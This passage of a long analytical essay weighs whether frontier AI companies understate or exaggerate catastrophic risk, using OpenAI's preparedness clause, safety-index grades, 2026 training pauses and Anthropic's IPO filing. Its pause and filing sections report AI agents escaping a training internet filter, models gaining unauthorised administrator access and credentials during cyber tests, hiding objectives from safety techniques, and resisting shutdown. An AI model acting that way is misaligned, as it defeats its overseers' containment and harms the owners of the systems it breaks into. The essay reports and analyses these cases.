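### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had made a narrower change ten months earlier, in April 2025. Its framework had required it to reduce risks to a set level before releasing a model or developing it further. OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

The adjustment clause in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI described the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". It presumably reasons that withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people once that ability is available elsewhere.

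Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Unlike Anthropic's later change, the clause applies only after a rival's release, and outsiders would know if OpenAI used it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met. If several companies adopted the same clause, standards could also fall step by step, with each company staying slightly more careful than the least careful one.

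### Why a weaker promise may be more candid

A company that openly accepts a danger because a rival would otherwise develop the technology first may be reckless, but it has not understated the risk. Anthropic made this kind of argument in February 2026, when it wrote that a pause by careful developers could make the world less safe if the least careful ones set the pace.

In the same policy, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to say so if one of its models seemed seriously dangerous, regardless of how dangerous competitors' models were. The August report, which admitted that the biological filters were missing, was one result. Although the policy promised less restraint, it also promised more disclosure, and only disclosure bears directly on whether Anthropic understates risk.

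The charge fits the old promise better, because until February 2026 a legislator could reasonably have believed that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, an Anthropic employee points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but concedes that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now saw such promises as worthless.

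This would amount to concealment if Anthropic's leaders had never expected to keep the promise, but no public evidence shows that. A sincere promise that proved too hard to keep would have misled readers just as much. In either case, the weaker text gives readers a more accurate idea of what Anthropic will do.

Some critics don't accept race pressure as an excuse. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says the companies are to blame for the race because they stalled regulation that would have bound all of them. Axios also reports that, around the same time, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department stopped using them. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. The dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes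 accept a commercial loss for a principle, and that a rival can quickly take the business.

### The July 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. The institute publishes the index twice a year. Seven outside reviewers grade each company from A to F in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators, and the institute averages their grades. In the table, "existential safety" means preparation for AI that could escape human control or cause human extinction.

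| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
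| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The top three companies each got their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety. The reviewers evidently thought these companies were better at telling people about risks than at preparing for the worst ones. But information sharing is an imprecise measure of candour. Its ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company that was entirely open about its models could still lose marks for disagreeing with the ban.

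Future of Life Institute (2026) describes the index as a way to put reputational pressure on companies whose competition may reward profits over safety, and the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the most worried reviewers lowered the averages. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to modify, because those companies' customers add the safety controls.

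One reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of recklessness, saying of new systems that they were now "planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That goes further than Anthropic's text, which no longer rules out such a release but contains no plan for one. Another reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, accused chief executives of understating the risk. He welcomed their recent gestures towards a slowdown but said they were "still not telling people how urgent the risk is", the institute reported. The grades don't show whether Krueger is right, because the reviewers assessed companies' practices and did not compare internal estimates of risk with public ones.

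The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grades reflect the loosened promises but none of the pauses that followed.

### What the companies stopped

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training twice and Anthropic once.

| | Length | Trigger | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer | The Hugging Face intrusion and signs that a new model, Astra, had critical hacking ability | "Great cost and delays", but no total |
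| Anthropic, disclosed around September 1 | Several weeks, for unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | No figure |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | 11 days | An agent got past an internet block during training | No figure |

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the first pause covered reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many tasks involving Astra were still on hold on August 18. Smaller training runs and product work continued. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would increase the computing needed for the monitored work by roughly 20 percent.

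In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) called the two-week pause the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety concerns. OpenAI was keeping a promise, because its framework had committed it to pause if a model reached the "Critical" threshold, and it believed Astra had. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The delay to its models may have cost far more.

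Anthropic's pause came to light later. On August 14, it said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. About two and a half weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Depending on the exact dates, Anthropic may have been in the middle of a pause, or just out of one, when it said that one would not be required. If so, it expressed less concern in public than its actions showed. The delay in disclosing the pause also makes it unlikely that Anthropic paused for the publicity.

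OpenAI's second pause began with a single training run, in which an agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The company stopped that run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts 11 days from the incident to the restart on October 1, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

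### Limited releases and a delayed share sale

OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra after deciding on August 7 that the model might have critical hacking ability. When it announced a broad release, it limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first and warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported. By September 10, less than five weeks after the August 7 decision, Astra was powering a new version of ChatGPT for banks.

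Earlier in the year, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June it publicly released Fable 5, a model with stronger safeguards. After customers complained that the models refused too many legitimate requests, Anthropic adjusted the safeguards and said the updated versions would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biological questions. Axios noted that the company was then close to publishing its share prospectus. The timing fits the motive argument, but blocking nurses and biology students is a real fault, and fixing it need not make a weapon easier to build. To judge whether the change increased risk, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests the new filters missed.

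OpenAI's delay of its share sale is the hardest of these decisions to interpret. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the company had filed confidentially in June. In September Altman said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. He argued that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders.

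But OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June, before the Hugging Face intrusion. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, cites a New York Times report that a leading concern then was the share sale by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, whose share price had jumped and then tumbled. Altman's phrase could also mean that investors would pay less while rogue agents were in the news. And OpenAI may have lost little by waiting, because it could still raise billions from private investors that autumn.

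### How much the pauses prove

A company that thought its models were safe would have little reason to stop its largest training run. OpenAI's disclosure of Astra's hacking ability is especially hard to explain as public relations, because Astra had no part in the Hugging Face intrusion and outsiders could not test it, so OpenAI could have kept quiet. Axios reported that Altman told an interviewer the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the incidents that led to its pause.

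On the other hand, both companies had strong reasons to be seen to act. The Hugging Face intrusion was already notorious. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* that OpenAI announced its second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The filter gap that led to that pause was not public until OpenAI volunteered it, but lawmakers were already pressing the company to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the first pause was a legitimate effort but also that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. As in the invented example, benefits like these make pausing less of a sacrifice.

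The pauses were also short, though that isn't necessarily a fault. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should take however long they need to meet a reasonable safety standard. Eleven days may be enough to fix a filter, but it is not enough to solve alignment, the problem Pachocki had raised in early September. OpenAI restarted with that problem unsolved and said it expected to "hit pause" again.

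The pauses did not end the race either. Nolan suggests that the two companies were competing to look the most safety-conscious without slowing so much that they would lose customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

The pauses are good evidence that both companies took the danger of escaping agents seriously and gave something up for a few weeks to reduce it, but much weaker evidence of what the companies believe about human extinction. An executive who feared only another embarrassing break-in would have paused for two weeks, and one who saw a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone might have done the same. A pause of many months, begun because of a private test result while rivals kept training, would be much harder to explain as damage control, but no frontier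 developer is known to have taken one.

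## What a company tells investors under legal liability

OpenAI and Anthropic chose how much to say about their pauses. Anthropic had less choice when it offered shares to the public, because buyers can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its offering document.

### Why lawyers want the warnings in

That document is the Form S-1, which companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Most of it is a prospectus, which describes the business, finances, managers and risk factors. The SEC's staff can ask for changes, but they don't vouch for the result. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

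Investors do much of the enforcing. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the filing misstated a material fact, or omitted one that was required or was needed to keep the filing from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the executives who sign the filing and the banks that sell the shares may also have to pay, unless they show that they took reasonable care.

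A company can be liable for a false statement of fact, such as whether a model broke into a server, even if it believed the statement, so the law can punish motivated reasoning as well as concealment. The law is more lenient about opinions, such as how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. In 2015, in a case against the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in such a filing isn't false just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it.

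A warning that may drive away a customer in an interview or a sales meeting protects the company in a prospectus, because investors who lose money can't easily complain about a risk they were told about. The protection is weaker if the company describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for telling them that its risks had not materially changed when it had already found a flaw that exposed users' data.

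People harmed by AI might sue Anthropic, as might shareholders. In its IPO filing, the company warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). A victim's lawyer could quote a blunt admission, so Anthropic's lawyers had reason to look for wording that would warn shareholders without conceding much.

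### Ninety-three pages of risk factors

Anthropic published the filing on October 26, 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the section's length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

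Length is a poor measure of how much a company says about catastrophe. Quantinuum wrote nearly three-quarters as much as Anthropic, yet Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business problems, such as its dependence on a few large customers and its commitments to pay for computing power it may not need.

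The passages on AI itself are more revealing. Anthropic wrote that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Ortutay reports that progress could also go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" because AI now contributes to the company's research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that misbehaving models could undermine safety research, because they increasingly carry it out. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

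Anthropic warns in the filing that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Trout estimates that American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of around $1.1 trillion, which gives a rough idea of the scale Anthropic had in mind. A loss they could not cover together would be far larger than that from any ordinary industrial accident.

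### Candid or muted?

Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning", and Nolan thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz (2026) took nearly the opposite view in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writing that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as prosaic, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

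His description fits the filing's best-known sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. The sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and says that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers lack appropriate safeguards. Anthropic reports the worry without saying whether it shares it. The sentence is also about advanced AI in general, whereas ABC News' subheading presented it as Anthropic's statement about its own products. Readers who saw only the headlines would have thought the filing was blunter than it was.

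The condition about safeguards also softens the sentence, because it implies that appropriate safeguards exist. In September, Evan Hubinger had written that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. An investor would have to combine the filing's conditional sentence with its passages on models outpacing safety measures to get a similar message.

Other passages are more direct. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It called its safeguards incomplete and said they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator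 access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The claim that Anthropic treats alignment as an ordinary software problem is only partly right. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a blogger's hostile commentary, quotes a passage in which Anthropic lists failing to follow instructions alongside bugs, errors and offensive outputs, as any software company might. But Anthropic also warns of "self-preserving behaviors" and of products that resist being shut down, which few software companies do.

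In the filing, Anthropic openly describes what its models have done but is cautious about where they might lead. The law encourages this, because investors can more easily sue over an omitted incident than over an omitted opinion. Anthropic may also have worded the passage on extinction cautiously with a victim's lawyer in mind as much as investors, since writing "concerns have been raised" admits less than writing "we believe".

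Earlier drafts could help explain the wording. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC, and US rules normally require a company to publish such drafts before it markets the shares. The draft prospectus contained the phrase about existential risks by late September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). If the June version lacked the words "within our organization", Anthropic probably added them because its staff had spoken out.

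### The same dangers in Anthropic's other documents

Anthropic and its staff have described several of these dangers elsewhere, to readers who were not being asked to buy shares.

| Danger | In the filing | Elsewhere in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | "Concerns have been raised" about it | Hubinger: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" |
| Flaws passing from one model to the next | They could compound and hurt Anthropic's ability to deploy its best models | June essay: misbehaviour could compound "until we lose control of them" |
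| Help with biological and chemical weapons | The most capable models have shown abilities that could help meaningfully | August risk report: models may help significantly but don't meet the threshold for novel weapons |
| AI speeding up AI research | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards | August risk report: a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |

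The passages on flaws are the best evidence for Mowshowitz's reading. The June essay and the filing describe much the same mechanism, but the outcome in the filing is a setback for Anthropic's products, while the essay refers directly to "the risks of humans losing control over AI systems" (quoted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Calls for Pausing Frontier AI Development as It Files for IPO*, 2026).

Part of the difference arises because each risk factor has to explain how an event could hurt the investment, so even a description of a disaster ends with adverse effects on the business. Outside the risk factors section, on page 186, Anthropic wrote more directly that misaligned AI "could corrupt institutional decision-making or cause large-scale harm", according to Carpenter. That is still milder than Amodei's January essay, which called it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's institutions were mature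 enough for the power AI would give them.

The filing is clearer about weapons than the risk report's headline finding, because it states the ability plainly and doesn't discuss the threshold. The two documents complement each other on the speed of research. Anthropic left its private doubt about its estimate out of the public version of the risk report, and it admits in the filing that it might notice an acceleration too late.

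Mowshowitz also found a tension in the business plan. By his reading, the plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it. In June, Anthropic had given recursive self-improvement as a reason to want the option to pause. A company can believe both, but investors who read the filing learn mainly why Anthropic needs to keep going.

### Risks to shareholders and risks to everyone else

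Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that the filing covers what AI could cost Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm Anthropic's products could do to other people. Working with Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that focuses on who bore the harm. He found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement".

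His examples, which include a doctor whose skills faded and a person wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm, are not catastrophic risks. But the objection applies more strongly to catastrophes. A disaster that bankrupted Anthropic would cost its shareholders the same whether it killed a hundred people or a hundred million, so a document written for shareholders need not distinguish between the two.

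This is mainly a criticism of what the law requires. Anthropic has a further duty, though, because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects. It already publishes something close to what Chakravorti wants on catastrophic risk. Its risk reports evaluate "the degree to which" its systems pose catastrophic risk to the public. Investors' right to sue over the prospectus doesn't extend to those reports, so Anthropic has the strongest legal reason to be complete in the prospectus, the document least concerned with the public.

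### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on May 20, also covers a frontier developer, because SpaceX owns xAI. Its 38 pages of risk factors deal with rockets and satellites as well as AI. If Mills is right that no company before Anthropic had gone to such extremes, SpaceX's warnings about AI were milder, even though Elon Musk has warned publicly about it for more than a decade. SpaceX and Anthropic were subject to the same law, so liability alone doesn't explain why Anthropic wrote so much. Companies and their lawyers have a good deal of freedom to decide what to stress.

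A few days before SpaceX's shares began trading in June, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reports that he was particularly worried about the chatbot Grok spreading information on weapons of mass destruction, and that neither company had commented. The claim is untested, but if it is true, investors might reasonably have wanted to know about his objections before buying shares.

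OpenAI has not published its risk factors. Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* reports that the company announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft because it expected the news to leak. OpenAI has since put off the IPO. If it goes ahead, readers will be able to compare its description of losing control of AI with Anthropic's.

### A warning without a probability

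A risk factor shows that a company acknowledges a danger, but very little about how likely the company thinks it is. An example with partly invented numbers shows why. Anthropic's investors paid $81.3 billion for their shares. Suppose the company omits a danger that would cut the value of those shares by 30 percent, or about $24 billion, and that the investors would have an even chance of winning that sum in court. If the danger has probability q, the omission costs the company an average of $12 billion × q.

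If adding a paragraph costs $1 million in lawyers' time and lost buyers, the company should add it whenever q is above about 1 in 12,000. It would therefore include the paragraph, possibly with identical wording, whether its own estimate was 0.01 percent or 10 percent. Adding a number would mostly create legal risk, since investors could later argue that the company had no proper basis for it. The sentence on existential risk contains no number, although Amodei has given one in interviews.

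This calculation doesn't apply directly to extinction, because no investors would be left to sue. The legal pressure comes from smaller events, such as a serious accident or a public backlash that leads to strict regulation. Anthropic may have included extinction because it believes the risk is real, or because leaving its chief executive's best-known warning out of the prospectus would have looked evasive.

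The filing is also consistent with Anthropic's rating of the risk from its models as "low", because a risk report assesses the models a company has now, while a prospectus has to cover what might happen to the business over many years. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, even Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence instead.

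Later filings may be more informative than the first. As a listed company, Anthropic has to keep its risk factors up to date, and if it changed "may" to "has", outsiders would learn that something had happened. A lawsuit could reveal more, because investors' lawyers can demand internal emails and estimates. Researchers could then compare these with the company's public statements, as they did with ExxonMobil's private forecasts.

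## The opposite charge: that companies exaggerate the danger

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI might threaten human existence, and they still paid a record sum for its shares. Some critics think that such warnings help sell the shares, and that AI companies have exaggerated the danger for years. Here, a company exaggerates a risk if it presents the risk as larger than its own evidence, or a fair outside reading of that evidence, supports.

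A company can also profit from an accurate warning. Showing that a warning helped a company establishes only a motive. The charge of exaggeration needs more evidence than that, and so does the argument from motive that companies understate risk.

### Danger as a sales pitch

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that extinction warnings can also promote the technology by suggesting that it is extraordinarily powerful. An insurer that believes a system could wipe out humanity, for example, may expect it to handle paperwork easily.

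Critics often point to June 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, its essay on AI that designs its own successors, three days after announcing that it had confidentially filed to go public. The company had recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers wondered whether Anthropic was stirring up hype before its stock market debut.

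Some academics doubted the essay too. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Tom's Hardware reported that Gary Marcus called the essay a "bait and switch" because Anthropic had shown that its engineers wrote code faster with AI, not that AI was improving itself.

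Marcus had a point about the evidence available in June. METR later assessed that AI had probably sped up Anthropic's progress, which gives the company more support, but speeding up progress is still far short of AI designing its successors without people. Giansiracusa also said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training and Musk had endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, though the companies had not agreed to slow down together.

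Some critics who call the warnings marketing mean that they make the company look responsible, not that fear sells the product. Marcus told AFP that the talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash", The Star reported. A commentary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called the companies' use of fear "a way to manufacture public trust". The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* suggested that policy papers might serve as "reputational insurance", which would let a company say later that it had warned everyone. If the warnings do make a company look responsible, a frightening essay about AI in general could leave readers less worried about the company that wrote it, which is close to what the motive argument predicts.

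### Danger as a distraction

Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, published a detailed version of this argument by its head of journalism, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). It begins with a December 1953 meeting at New York's Plaza Hotel, where cigarette executives decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a new method, talking about future threats instead of disputing present ones.

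By this account, politicians in early 2023 were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Musk and other executives then called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them paused their own work. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later she praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

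Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it, which required no secret plan. AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), says that the group takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that extreme positions, both hopeful and fearful, weaken efforts to govern AI.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, made a related complaint to a US Senate committee in November 2023 (*Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*). She said several companies had cut or closed their AI ethics teams, then sought government and charitable money to study the unknown risks of future models. She added that many of the same companies' leaders warned that regulation would slow this work. Vallor took their message to be that governments should stand aside while the companies protected everyone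 from "the AI bogeyman". She blamed politicians more than the companies, which she compared to a dog that chases a child on a bicycle because its owner hasn't leashed it.

There is reasonable evidence that the subject of debate changed in 2023, but much less that the change protected companies from regulation. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates present-day uses such as hiring as well as the most capable models. Altman's first Senate hearing also fits badly with the theory that executives talk about extinction to distract from present harms. Asked about his biggest nightmare, he talked about jobs, though the question gave him an excellent opportunity to bring up extinction.

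### Sacks, Amodei and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or one company in it, turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. A large AI developer could frighten lawmakers into passing rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. The best-known accuser is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

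The dispute resumed in August 2026 on All-In, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker, an investor, said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the long reply that Amodei then wrote on X.

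Amodei argued that whether regulation helps large companies depends on what the rules require. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, itself included, and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies whose revenue or training costs fell below a threshold, or applied only to the most advanced models. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models take so much computing to train and run, but said this was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to survive. He also wanted rules that left room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

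Baker had blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that a fairer criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised, such as curing cancer.

Sacks was not persuaded. He said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences, and that models would be held up awaiting approval while China carried on without such limits. He also pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed the remark Baker attributed to him. Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, sided mostly with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he accepted that big chains probably find such rules easier to follow.

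Amodei's answer works well for the smallest companies but less well for those trying to catch up. Suppose a law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and costs every other company $65 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, so the law would cost it 0.1 percent of revenue. A challenger with revenue of $1 billion would pay 6.5 percent. A start-up with ten staff would pay nothing, but it poses no immediate threat to Anthropic. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported a similar objection from critics, who said a slowdown could entrench the leading developers just as others were trying to catch up.

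The three steps that Amodei proposed in September can be judged in the same way. Cheng (2026) describes them in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Companies would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally their governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Admitting evaluators burdens Anthropic but not start-ups. An agreement among the leading companies about how fast to improve their products is much closer to what Sacks fears, even if everyone who signs it is sincere.

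A company can also call for restraint in a form that suits it. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who opposes a slowdown but thought a company that wanted one should stop using its best model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. Anthropic was doing the opposite. Howard's test is demanding, since people who might misuse the model would also get access. But he was right that Anthropic's version of restraint left its lead intact.

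Vallor says companies use alarm to keep regulation away, while Sacks says one company uses it to bring regulation in, which is almost the opposite strategy. A company could do both if it wanted few rules on today's products and strict ones on future models. But the same warnings can't have been a tactic both for blocking a law and for getting it passed, and a critic who switches between the two explanations as needed can treat any lobbying record as evidence of a scheme.

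### How well the replies stand up

Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger sympathetic to AI safety, calls all these stories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

To support the first point, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is good evidence that the worry isn't confined to people who sell AI. But these figures don't compare academics with company staff, so they don't show whether the two groups are equally worried.

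Academics may also have picked up ideas from the industry, or the industry from them. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor describes challenging Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher and one of the field's founders, over his warnings about "superhuman" AI. She thinks such language devalues human beings, whether people use it to promise triumph or predict doom, and that it does more harm than ordinary marketing. Her example also suggests that people with no AI product to sell find the idea convincing.

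The AI industry has spread the story of extinction by AI, but didn't invent it. Researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were warning about advanced AI before DeepMind existed, and Altman wrote his bluntest essay on the danger ten months before OpenAI launched. This history counts strongly against one version of the charge, found in Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which presents extinction by AI as a story that the industry itself imposed.

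But an early warning can also serve the interests of the person who gives it. In 2015 Altman emailed Musk about stopping AI development, and Musk became one of OpenAI's founding backers. Altman probably meant what he wrote, but it also helped him that Musk was rich and shared his fear.

Safety advocates add that executives at Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon have mostly dismissed the risk of extinction. If frightening people sold AI, these companies would presumably have tried it. This is a strong objection to the idea that warnings benefit every AI company, but a small company may gain from a warning that would hurt a large one. A new laboratory needs one wealthy backer and perhaps 50 gifted researchers, so it may do well even if its warnings excite one person in a thousand and repel everyone else. Microsoft sells to millions of cautious businesses and would suffer if it repelled most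 of them. This might explain the warnings from OpenAI in 2015 or Anthropic in 2021, when each was new. It explains less well why Amodei was still warning in 2026, when Anthropic was itself a very large company, although by then a reputation for caution was part of what it sold.

Few industries advertise a product by calling it lethal. Kayser-Bril himself notes that the nuclear industry always played down its accidents. Arms makers do advertise how deadly their products are, but they promise the buyer control over them. In April 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. A bank's security team might hear that as a recommendation, but a warning that future models may escape human control gives the bank no reason to want one. The sales-pitch theory is therefore more plausible for warnings about what a model can do than for warnings that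 it may escape human control.

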